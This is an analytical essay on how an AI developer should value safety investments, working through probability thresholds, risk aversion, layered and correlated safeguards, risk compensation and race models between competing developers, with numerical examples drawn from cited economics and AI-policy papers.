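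The rule's result also depends on how finely people divide the possibilities. A 2 percent risk of catastrophe might consist of 400 separate scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000. A developer that applied Buffon's threshold to each scenario would ignore the entire risk. To avoid this, it would have to group the scenarios before applying the threshold, and the rule doesn't specify how. The same problem arises across companies. If a thousand developers each ran an independent risk of 1 in 20,000 and ignored it, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5 percent.

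Thresholds also produce an extreme certainty effect. Under Buffon's rule, a reduction in risk from 1.1 to 0.9 in 10,000 would count as removing the whole danger, and any further reduction would be worth nothing.

The proposed thresholds apply to the probability of an outcome, and the chance of catastrophe is 2.0 percent without the two weeks of testing and 1.9 percent with them. Both are far above even Buffon's threshold, so the testing does not resemble Pascal's mugging, although it lowers the risk by only 1 in 1,000. If a developer ignored every change of a tenth of a percentage point, it could skip 20 such measures in turn and go from no risk to 2 percent without ever counting the increase.

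Applying the threshold to the chance that the tests make the difference would not help either, because a threshold above 1 in 1,000 would rule out many ordinary precautions. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, roughly 1 in 8,500 of the population. Wearing a seat belt for a year lowers most people's risk of death by less than that, but few people think the reduction is too small to matter.

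The value of the tests also doesn't depend on an astronomically large payoff. In the running example, they are worth 0.09 units because a developer might lose 90 units that it already has. A project is much closer to the mugging if it is said to lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion and its cost is justified by the number of people who might live over the next billion years. No one could use tests or accident records to distinguish so small an effect from zero, or from a slight increase in the risk. If the project is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many future people the calculation includes.

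## Should many small safety investments be valued one by one or together?

A developer can value a small safety measure on its own if it guards against a separate danger and the whole safety budget is small. The developer should value measures together when they overlap, depend on one another, or together cost a large share of its wealth.

### Small payments and Rabin's theorem

For a developer with logarithmic utility and 100 units of wealth, the last cent of a 0.1-unit payment hurts only 0.1 percent more than the first. Even if a catastrophe had left it with 10 units, the difference would be only 1 percent. The developer can therefore count the cost almost as a risk-neutral company would. If two weeks of testing are equally likely to cost 0.05 or 0.15 units, it can treat the cost as 0.1, because it would pay less than a ten-thousandth of a unit to remove the uncertainty. The benefit of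 testing still depends on the whole utility curve, because a catastrophe would cost the developer 90 units.

Suppose a company worth $800 billion could build a new testing tool for $100 million. The tool is equally likely to be useless or to save $210 million on later tests, so the company would either lose $100 million or gain $110 million. The finance director rejects the proposal, saying the company is "risk averse".

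Rabin's calibration theorem, in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), generalizes the earlier example of the $10 bet and shows how implausible this explanation is. If a concave value function makes the company refuse this gamble at every level of wealth, the company must also refuse an even chance of losing $1 billion or gaining any sum, however large. Likewise, in one of Rabin's examples with the same proportions, a person who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

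The proof compares the value of gains and losses. Let *r* be the value to the company of the last $100 million it owns. Since it refuses the gamble, a gain of $110 million is worth at most *r*. It would refuse again at its new level of wealth, so the next $110 million is worth at most 10/11 of *r*, and each further $110 million is worth at most 10/11 of the one before. An endless series of such gains is therefore worth no more than 11*r* in total. The first $200 million the company loses is worth at least 2*r*, and each further $200 million is worth at least 1.1 times as much as the one before. A loss of $1 billion therefore takes away at least 12.2*r*, which is more than any gain can add.

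A company of this size with logarithmic utility would give up only about $6,900 of the testing tool's $5 million average gain to remove the risk. The finance director must therefore have some other reason for refusing the tool, such as loss aversion or fear of blame. Risk aversion is an even weaker reason to refuse a cheap measure that makes an unlikely catastrophe less likely, because it usually raises the value of such a measure.

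Cox and Sadiraj, as reported by Schechter (2006) in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, argue that the problem arises if utility depends on wealth, but not if it depends on income. But a company that values each gain or loss separately from its total wealth is measuring from a reference point, so its choices can change with how it divides its accounts. Abandoning expected utility theory doesn't necessarily help either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to general alternatives.

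### Samuelson's bet

The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), describes offering colleagues a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The colleague thought the law of averages would then make him almost certain to come out ahead.

He was right about the odds. He needed to win only 34 of the 100 tosses to make money, and the chance of that is over 99 percent. But Samuelson proved that someone who maximizes expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might lead to, must refuse the whole series. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, such a person would rather skip the last one, so the series is better without it. The same is then true of the toss before it, and so on back to the first.

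Repeating a bet increases the total risk, although the risk shrinks relative to the average gain. One bet gains $50 on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $150. A hundred bets gain $5,000 on average, but the standard deviation rises to $1,500 and the largest possible loss to $10,000. Samuelson says that to reduce the risk itself, his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Together, these also gain $50 on average, but with a standard deviation of only $15. Spreading a company's risk among many shareholders works the same way.

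Samuelson also warns against choosing whatever will probably leave you better off. A developer following that rule would never pay for the two weeks of testing, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 the testing costs money and prevents no catastrophe.

He noted a limitation of his theorem in a footnote. A person who refuses one bet today might accept it when richer, and a long series of bets might make them richer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, studied when people who maximize expected utility would accept a long enough series of good bets that they would refuse individually. According to Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Ross's conditions require a limit on how bad losses can be and no limit on how good gains can be.

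Whelan finds that the usual value functions, which make people less averse to a given gamble as they get richer, do not meet these conditions. A person with the −1/wealth function needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets but $1,103 to accept 11. Some people should therefore accept one bet and refuse two. Whelan proves this for small bets and calculates it for larger ones, leaving out any series in which people could lose more than they own.

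### Narrow bracketing

The colleague's answer makes sense if he is loss averse and considers the bets together. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, one bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 225 = −12.5 to him. Two bets have a one-quarter chance of gaining $400, a one-half chance of gaining $100 and a one-quarter chance of losing $200, so together they are worth +37.5. A win on one bet offsets a loss on the other, so he counts a loss only if he loses both.

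If someone offered him the same bets one at a time, however, he might refuse them all. In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) call making each choice in isolation "narrow bracketing" and considering the consequences of all the choices together "broad bracketing". Broad bracketing generally leads to better results, but they find that people often fail to do it even when they could. In the three experiments in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, participants made several small decisions at once, and 85 to 100 percent of them made choices that were inconsistent with broad bracketing.

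Companies encourage narrow bracketing when they judge each manager by one project. Suppose 20 team leaders each turn down a safety tool that is equally likely to lose the company $1 million or earn it $2 million. Each leader avoids an even chance of an embarrassing failure, but their refusals together cost the company $10 million on average. If all 20 had accepted and the tools had succeeded or failed independently, the company would have had a 6 percent chance of losing money overall.

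Broad bracketing, or valuing many choices together, cannot make the risk of a terminal catastrophe average out, because nobody would be left to benefit from later gains. A developer that makes 100 releases, each with an independent 2 percent risk of such a catastrophe, has a 13.3 percent chance of surviving them all. If extra testing lowers each risk to 1.9 percent, that chance rises to 14.7 percent. The 100 reductions of 0.1 percentage points sum to 10 points but raise the chance of survival by only 1.4, because many of the tests protect against a catastrophe that another release would have caused anyway.

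### Layers of protection

The same thing happens when several safeguards protect a single release. Suppose the baseline risk is 10 percent and the developer can add three layers of protection, such as tests before release, filters on the model's answers and monitoring of its use. Each layer halves the remaining risk, so the first removes 5 percentage points, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. The developer can count the layers in any order, so the reduction attributed to the same layer can be as large as 5 points or as small as 1.25.

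*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Its rule for layers that fail independently is to multiply together each layer's probability of missing an attack. It follows that a layer is worth the baseline risk, times the share of attacks that all the other layers would miss, times the share of those that this layer stops, times the loss. If a catastrophe means a loss of 90 units and each layer costs 2, a risk-neutral developer faces these choices.

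| Layers bought | Remaining risk | Value of the reduction | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 4.50 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 6.75 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 7.88 | 6 | 1.88 |

The developer should buy two layers. If it valued each layer as though it were the only one, it would buy all three and count their total benefit as 13.5 units instead of the true 7.88. If it valued each as though the other two were already in place, it would buy none, because each would seem worth only 1.13 units.

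Averaging each layer's contribution over all possible orders does not solve the problem either. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and here it is about 2.9 points per layer, worth 2.6 units. It is a fair way to share credit among three teams, but a developer who relied on it would buy the third layer at a loss. The developer should base a purchase on how much the layer adds to the safeguards that will actually be in place.

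Other measures are worthless on their own. An alarm that detects dangerous behavior, for example, is useful only if the developer also has a way of stopping the model, and vice versa. Suppose the two together lower the risk from 10 to 6 percent, and each costs 1 unit. A developer that values them one by one will reject both, although the pair is worth 3.6 units and costs 2. Once it has bought either, the other is worth 3.6 units. A company that approves safety spending item by item will therefore tend to buy too many measures that duplicate one another and too few that work only in combination.

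### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of several safety techniques gives the chance that all of them fail together only if the failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in 10 billion. If all ten always fail in the same conditions, the chance is still one in ten, and the last nine techniques add nothing.

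Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely with seven conditions in which such techniques might fail. They tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share failure conditions, though with notable differences. One possible shared cause is economic, since a developer under pressure may be unwilling to pay for any of the techniques if safety makes a system less useful. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can suggest which techniques might fail together but cannot provide the probabilities a developer would need to value the techniques.

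One argument is that techniques with unusual weaknesses are disproportionately valuable, even if they fail more often. Suppose a developer's first layer of safeguards has cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent. One candidate for the second layer would stop 60 percent of dangers on its own, but only 20 percent of those that get past the first layer. Another would stop only 40 percent on its own, but it fails independently of the first layer, so it would also stop 40 percent of the dangers that get past it. The candidate that is stronger on its own would therefore remove 1 percentage point of risk and the weaker one 2, which makes the weaker one worth twice as much. A developer can learn which candidate is worth more only by testing both on dangers that its present safeguards miss.

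### Several catastrophes at once

Even safeguards against unrelated dangers can affect one another's value, because all the losses fall on the same developer. Courbage, Loubergé and Peter (2017), in *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks*, study a risk-averse person who pays for prevention now to avoid losses later. They find that adding a second possible loss makes the person spend more on preventing the first, because the first loss would hurt more if the second had already made the person poorer. This holds whether the two risks are positively or negatively correlated, as long as both losses can happen together.

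For example, suppose a developer with logarithmic utility could face two accidents, each of which would cost it 45 of its 100 units. It pays for prevention out of this year's money, and the accidents can reduce only next year's. If only the first accident is possible, the developer will pay 0.60 units for each percentage point cut from that accident's probability. If the second has an independent 10 percent chance of happening, the developer will pay 0.71. If the second would happen in half the cases where the first would, even if the first were prevented, the developer will pay 1.15.

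Conversely, lowering the chance of the second accident from 10 to 5 percent reduces the price of preventing the first from 0.71 to 0.65. Spending on the second also leaves less money for the first. Courbage and his coauthors conclude that the two kinds of prevention are substitutes, and that if a government requires people to spend more on one risk, they may spend less on another. Under their assumptions, total spending rises when the risks become more closely linked, but spending on the less effective measure may fall.

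The interaction becomes much stronger when prevention uses up a large part of what a society has. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) begins with two catastrophes, each certain to halve future consumption unless society prevents it. With the −1/wealth value function, society would permanently give up 40 percent of its consumption to prevent either one. It would give up 60 percent to prevent both, rather than the 80 percent from adding the two separate values, because each further sacrifice hurts more when people are poorer.

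If preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society should carry out only one. After it has paid for the first, preventing the second is worth 33 percent of the remaining consumption but costs 35 percent. Preventing both would still be better than preventing neither, so testing the two as a single package would also lead to the wrong choice, and society has to compare every combination.

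Martin and Pindyck then extend this to catastrophes that strike at random and can recur. They sum up the result as benefits that add and costs that multiply. For each catastrophe, let *B* be the benefit of preventing it and *K* the cost, both as proportional changes in utility. Society should choose the set of projects that maximizes

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s).

Once it has decided to prevent the first catastrophe, it should prevent the second only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. So if the first project is very valuable, B₂/K₂ must be high to justify the second.

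Choosing the best project first and then the next best can also miss the best set of projects. In one of their examples, the most valuable single project costs a third of consumption and is worth half. Two others each cost 20 percent and are worth 37.5 percent. Society does better with all three than with the first alone, but it does best with only the two smaller ones.

Small projects cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose preventing each of many small catastrophes would cost society 1.5 percent of its consumption and be worth 2 percent. With the −1/wealth function, society should stop after preventing 17, having given up about 23 percent of its consumption. With more strongly curved functions, it should stop after nine, or even six. A developer could likewise spend too much by approving dozens of individually sensible measures without adding up their costs.

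The model supports this conclusion only under certain assumptions. With a logarithmic value function, the ordinary rule works, and society should carry out every project worth more than it costs. It also works if costs and benefits both change the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, though Martin and Pindyck think this is a less reasonable way to treat costs. They apply the model to seven real dangers, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change, using figures they call speculative. With the −1/wealth function, society should prevent five of the seven, but not a climate catastrophe. With a more strongly curved function, it should prevent a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism.

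### When one price is enough

A single price per percentage point works well when the whole program of safety measures, and not just each measure, is small compared with the developer's wealth. Suppose the logarithmic developer has a 2 percent baseline and is considering ten measures against separate dangers that could each cause the same 90-unit loss. Each measure costs 0.05 units and removes 0.05 percentage points. Buying all ten lowers the risk to 1.5 percent and raises the price the developer should pay per point from 1.95 units to 2.05. If the developer used 1.95 throughout, its price would be off by at most 5 percent, which is probably much less than the error in its engineers' estimates.

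The price is less stable when the program changes the baseline a lot. If the three layers cut the risk from 10 to 1.25 percent, the logarithmic developer's price rises from 1.21 to about 2.07 units per point, even before subtracting the layers' cost. The developer would have to recalculate the price as the program proceeds or compare whole programs.

The developer also has to measure how much each investment reduces risk with its other safeguards in place. It should treat measures that work only together as one purchase, and choose between measures that do the same job, even when its budget is small. Two filters that catch exactly the same faults are worth no more than one, however little each costs per point of risk reduction.

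## Can the developer's own response, or its rivals, cancel the gain?

Two more weeks of testing lower the risk of catastrophe from 2.0 to 1.9 percent only if everyone otherwise behaves as before. But the developer may use the safer model more boldly, and its rivals may speed up or slow down. These reactions can shrink the gain, turn it into a loss, or enlarge it.

### Using a safer system more boldly

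Risk compensation means using a safer system more boldly, which cancels some or all of the safety gain. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Later studies found strong evidence of the effect in NASCAR races, but many studies of other activities found little or none. An AI developer could react as Peltzman thought drivers did. For example, training with human feedback makes models more reliable, which may have made companies willing to release more capable ones.

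A simple model shows how far this can go. Let *C* stand for how capable an AI system is and how widely the developer deploys it, and let *S* be the amount of safety work. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and life without AI at *k*, and each unit of *C* adds 1 if no catastrophe happens. It takes *S* as given and chooses *C* to maximize

(C + k) × e^(−C/S).

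Increasing *C* raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the second at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer does best where the two rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*, or at *C* = 0 if *S* is less than *k*. When *C* = *S* − *k*, the chance of survival is e^(*k*/*S* − 1). The table shows what happens when safety work doubles from 2 to 4.

| Value of life without AI (*k*) | Best *C* when *S* is 2 | Survival | Best *C* when *S* is 4 | Survival |
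|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (better than catastrophe) | 1 | 61% | 3 | 47% |
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 2 | 37% | 4 | 37% |
| −1 (worse than catastrophe) | 3 | 22% | 5 | 29% |

Most people would choose the top row, and there the safety work backfires. If the developer left *C* at 1, doubling the safety work would raise the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent. Instead the developer raises *C* to 3, which doubles what it gets if all goes well from 2 to 4 but cuts the chance of survival to 47 percent. Its expected utility still rises, from 1.21 to 1.89, because it trades the extra safety for something it values more.

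In this model, safety work means that each unit of capability, *C*, reduces the chance of survival by less. When *k* is 1 and *S* is no more than 1, the developer doesn't deploy AI and survival is certain. Enough safety work makes AI worth deploying despite the danger, so survival is no longer certain. Similarly, if airplanes still crashed as often as the earliest prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes.

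The public may not share the developer's gain. Suppose other people also value life without AI at 1, but value each unit of *C* less than the developer does. Doubling the safety work then leaves them worse off on average if they value a unit less than about one-sixth as much as the developer does.

### When benefits run out

The result depends on the benefits of AI growing without limit. If they level off, as they do for a developer whose value function has a ceiling, extra safety eventually stops making extra boldness worthwhile. Suppose *C* can't rise above 3 and *k* is still 1. As *S* rises from 2 to 4, survival falls from 61 to 47 percent, as before. But *C* has then reached its limit, so further safety work can only raise survival, which returns to 61 percent when *S* is 6 and reaches 78 percent when *S* is 12.

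Once planes were safe enough for mass use, further safety improvements greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight, because flying more recklessly would have saved passengers only a little time and money. A racing driver, by contrast, can use a slightly safer car to drive faster and improve the chance of winning. Risk compensation is therefore strongest when fear of an accident makes people hold back a lot. A developer that already releases its models as fast as it can has little room to compensate.

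A limit imposed from outside has the same effect as a natural one. If a regulator capped *C* at 1, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 would raise survival to 78 percent. A developer can also choose safety work that is hard to use as a reason for taking more risk, such as repairs that make the model it is about to release safer but don't allow it to release a more dangerous one. Even if extra risk-taking eventually cancels the whole gain, that may take years, and the risk is lower in the meantime.

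Overconfidence makes matters worse. If the developer thinks its safety work is twice as effective as it is, then at an *S* of 2 it chooses a *C* of 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival is 22 percent instead of 61 percent.

For small investments in safety, risk compensation barely affects how much the developer gains. Raising *S* from 2 to 2.1 adds 0.029 to its expected utility if it keeps *C* at 1, and 0.031 if it adjusts *C* to the new best level. But the chance of survival rises to 62 percent if *C* stays the same and falls to 59 percent if the developer adjusts it. So a developer can value a small safety measure as though its own behavior won't change, but a regulator who assumes the developer's behavior won't change may approve a measure that makes the public less safe.

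In the earlier example, a measure costs $200 million and is worth $500 million to society. Ignoring any benefit from bolder use, the measure remains worthwhile for society as long as the developer's response cancels less than 60 percent of the reduction in risk.

### The doomed climber

Safety work might do harm even if nobody becomes bolder. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so with it she would probably die rather than break a few bones.

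They argue that AI safety may be like the chalk. Suppose an AI system is certain to fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Suppose also that a failure is worse the more powerful the system is, and that safety measures delay the first failure until the system is more powerful. Safety measures then make the expected outcome worse, so we shouldn't take them.

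This argument depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of damage and a late one 90. A measure that only postpones failure then adds 80 units of damage. If the measure might also prevent failure altogether, it is worthwhile once the chance of prevention exceeds about 89 percent. If the late failure would do only 20 units of damage, the threshold falls to 50 percent.

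Cappelen and colleagues doubt the reply that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires a precision that destruction doesn't. Even if AI strengthened both sides equally, chance fluctuations would sooner or later put harm ahead. They are also skeptical of relying on measures that limit the damage, like a net under the climber, since undoing harm is often harder than preventing it. But they concede that some measures can help with both prevention and damage control, as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher and also let her slow her fall.

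The most damaging reply is that the first failure may not be the last. A fall ends the climb, but a company might repair its system after an early failure and carry on. The world would then suffer both failures, losing 100 units instead of 90. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we obviously should, even though the first attack will then be much larger. They answer that an AI catastrophe isn't certain in the way the later attacks are, and that a good safety record might attract money and bring the catastrophe sooner.

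The argument therefore holds only if early failures change what people do afterward. A visible accident can push companies and governments to spend more on safety, so work that only prevents small accidents may weaken the pressure for larger reforms. But relying on this means accepting thousands of deaths in the hope that people will react sensibly.

In an online discussion of Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's paper, one reader asked whether the premise of certain failure assumes the conclusion. Another pointed out that many people who worry about AI want to pause its development, and that a pause does not help the climber get any higher. Svarc argues that a related paper by Cappelen and others does not substantiate the claim that extremely powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity.

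If a developer runs a 2 percent risk of failure per release, failure is unlikely in any one release but likely over a hundred. The climber argument is therefore a reason to be wary of safety work whose main effect is to make a long series of more powerful releases possible, but a weak reason to skip two weeks of testing on a model that the developer will release anyway.

### The safety tax

Rivals make safety a greater sacrifice for a developer, because the time and computing power it spends on safety don't help it stay ahead. The safety tax is the extra cost of deploying a safe AI system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model a race centred on this cost in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*.

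Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all developers. If no disaster happens, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. A disaster destroys the prize and also costs each developer an amount *d*, which may differ between them. The odds that a developer does not cause a disaster are

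s = A × X^α × p^(−θ),

where *X* is its computing power for safety and *p* is its performance. *A* and α describe how well computing power produces safety, and θ describes the safety tax. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe.

Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, and the developer starts with a 2 percent risk of disaster (odds of 49 to 1 against). If it doubles the computing power for both, the risk falls to 1.4 percent when θ is 0, stays at 2 percent when θ is 1, and rises to 2.8 percent when θ is 2. This is why Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power makes a race between identical developers safer if the safety tax is low and more dangerous if it is high.

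The model also shows how much of its chance of winning the race a developer will give up for safety. Let *q* be that chance, and let *d* be the harm a disaster does to the developer beyond the loss of the prize, as a multiple of the prize's value. If a disaster is unlikely, and leaving aside the cost of computing power, the developer will give up about *q* + *d* percentage points of its chance of winning to lower the risk of disaster by one point. If developers are equal and lose only the prize in a disaster, each will give up half a point in a race of two and a third of a point in a race of three. If a disaster is also as bad as the prize is good, each figure rises by one point. A developer will therefore give up less for safety when it has more equal rivals, and more when a disaster would be worse for it.

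That helps explain why a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely. The others can no longer compete, so the subsidized developer can focus on safety instead of performance. But a modest subsidy can make things worse.

Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the developer that fears disaster more, rather than its rival, is often the wrong choice. In one of their examples, one developer treats disaster as twice as bad as its rival does, and a subsidy halves the price of computing power for one of them. Subsidizing the less cautious developer gives the safer result at every level of the safety tax they show. This is because a less cautious developer that falls behind cuts corners to catch up, and the cautious one may be unable to make up for the added risk. If the less cautious developer is ahead, it feels less pressure, and its cautious rival won't sacrifice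 much safety to overtake it. But when safety is easier to produce and performance is harder, subsidizing the cautious developer is better if the safety tax is high.

The answer also changes if developers disagree about how hard safety is. When only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far easier than the other does, it is better to subsidize the developer that thinks safety is harder. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many sets of parameter values and did not prove these results in general.

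### Losing the lead to a less careful rival

A developer can use the same reasoning to check whether a delay makes the world safer. Suppose two companies are equally likely to win, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The cautious company's system has a 2 percent risk of causing one and its rival's has 5 percent, so the total risk is 3.5 percent. Two weeks of testing would reduce the cautious company's risk to 1.9 percent. If the delay lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point, the total risk falls to 3.48 percent. If the drop is two points, the total rises to 3.51 percent. The testing reduces the total risk only if the drop is less than about 1.6 points.

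This is the best argument that a careful company mustn't fall behind, but it depends on the rival being more dangerous. If both start with a 2 percent risk, the tests make the world safer no matter how much of its lead the company loses, though the benefit shrinks as it loses more. The same is true if each system can cause a catastrophe whether or not it wins.

Companies are poor judges of this, since each has an interest in believing it is the careful one. If both companies in the example think their own risk is 2 percent and the other's is 5, both will skip any test that loses them more than 1.6 points, and at least one of them will be wrong.

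### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competition can make developers ignore the size of a catastrophe altogether. The model has two identical, risk-neutral players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. Deployment costs *I* and succeeds with probability π. Success gives the first player a prize *V* and leaves the other with nothing. Failure costs both players *D*, whichever of them caused it. The expected payoffs are

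first player: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose deployment costs 10 units, succeeds 90 percent of the time and causes a loss of 200 to each player if it fails. Going first beats going second once the prize exceeds 11.1 units, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 33.3. Tan calls the range between these figures the suicide region, because players there rush into a gamble they expect to lose. If the loss from catastrophe rises to 1,000, the lower figure stays at 11.1 and the upper one rises to 122.2, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without discouraging anyone from racing.

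A player that thinks it is safer than its rival has an even stronger motive to go first. If it believes the rival would succeed only 87 percent of the time, it will deploy for a prize of just 4.4 units. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium and notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their own speed this way.

However, the conclusion depends on what happens if a player waits. Take a prize of 20 units, which lies inside the suicide region.

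| | Rival also waits | Rival deploys if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0 | −20 |
| You deploy first | −12 | −12 |

*Your expected payoff in units.*

Deploying is the better choice only if the rival is about to deploy. If each player expects the other to wait, neither has a reason to deploy, because doing so would turn a payoff of 0 into an expected loss of 12. Tan assumes by default that the rival will accelerate, on the grounds that the race has already begun. The model therefore shows how fear of a rival can sustain a ruinous race, but it doesn't show that the race is inevitable.

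Safety spending still has value, because the cancellation applies to the decision about when to deploy at a given level of safety. A player that is going to deploy first bears the full loss if its system fails, so with a prize of 20 units, raising its own chance of success by one percentage point is worth 2.2 units to it. It will pay for any measure that achieves this for less and doesn't slow it down, but it won't accept a delay that would let its rival win.

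Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the loser received 40 percent of the prize in the example, neither player would want to deploy until the prize reached 55.6 units, which is also where deployment starts to benefit them jointly. A deposit that a player forfeits for deploying without a safety certificate would also help, but it would have to be twice the loss from catastrophe to have the same effect, and no company could pay that if the loss were global ruin.

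### When shared danger slows the race

Other models of a shared catastrophe lead to nearly the opposite conclusion. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time and observe each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, keeping pace is still an equilibrium but racing is not, because at least one firm would do better to change course.

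Suppose that two firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year when both develop at full speed, and that safety research advances at half that speed. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than about 10 percent a year. If safety research advances at three-quarters of full speed, this threshold falls to 5 percent, because the firms give up less growth by keeping pace. A firm might still try to pull ahead, but faster safety progress favors restraint in this model, so better safety methods can make rivals more cautious instead of bolder.

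The models differ mainly in what a firm gets by holding back. In Tan's model, the firm that waits loses everything when its rival deploys. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it keeps earning profits and can catch up if the other firm pulls ahead. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) falls between the two, finding that when the danger is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. Fudenberg and Koh also show that restraint is more likely to break down if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

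How much one company's caution achieves depends partly on how many companies are racing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each take into account only a third of the danger their speed creates. The baseline assumes a 75 percent risk of catastrophe when all three race, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and not an estimate of the true risk. If all three slowed to the pace that is jointly best for them, the risk would fall to 6 percent. If only one did, the others would cut the share of computing power they give to capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. One company's restraint thus achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would, and its rivals' response adds slightly to that gain instead of cancelling it.

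Gan also finds partial risk compensation. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same speed. But they race faster, so it falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements Gan tests, the faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. These figures come from a model with very high risks, so they are at most a rough guide to what happens when the risk is 2 percent.

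An experiment offers some evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

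Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their attitudes to risk in a separate test did not predict their choices. But the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. These patterns emerged from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and each player risked only a private setback, not a shared catastrophe. Still, they suggest that a company's rivals may follow its example, whether it is visibly cautious or cuts corners.

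### Counting only the risk you add

Companies sometimes defend a dangerous project by pointing to its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what others are already creating. They argue, for example, that a fourth release makes little difference if three rivals are about to release similar models.

Suppose each developer has an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whether humanity survives depends on the first such AI, which has only a 10 percent chance of being safe enough.

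| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds in building it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points to the risk, because the other two would probably cause a catastrophe without it. This is a valid point about consequences. If nothing the third developer does will change how the others behave, withdrawing would lower the risk by only 2.88 points, and it would be a mistake to decide as if withdrawing would remove the full 89.28.

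But each of the three developers can say the same. Their marginal risks add up to 8.64 points, although together they create a risk of more than 89 percent, all of which would disappear if they all withdrew. If each developer counts only its marginal risk, nobody is held responsible for most of the danger, and an agreement to stop looks almost worthless to each of them.

The argument is also much weaker when risks are small. If three developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 5.9 percent. The third developer adds 1.9 percentage points, almost its full 2 percent, so the risk from the other two hardly excuses its own. It would add less if the developers' systems were likely to fail in the same circumstances, which is plausible because they use similar methods. But a developer that relies on this overlap should have evidence for it.

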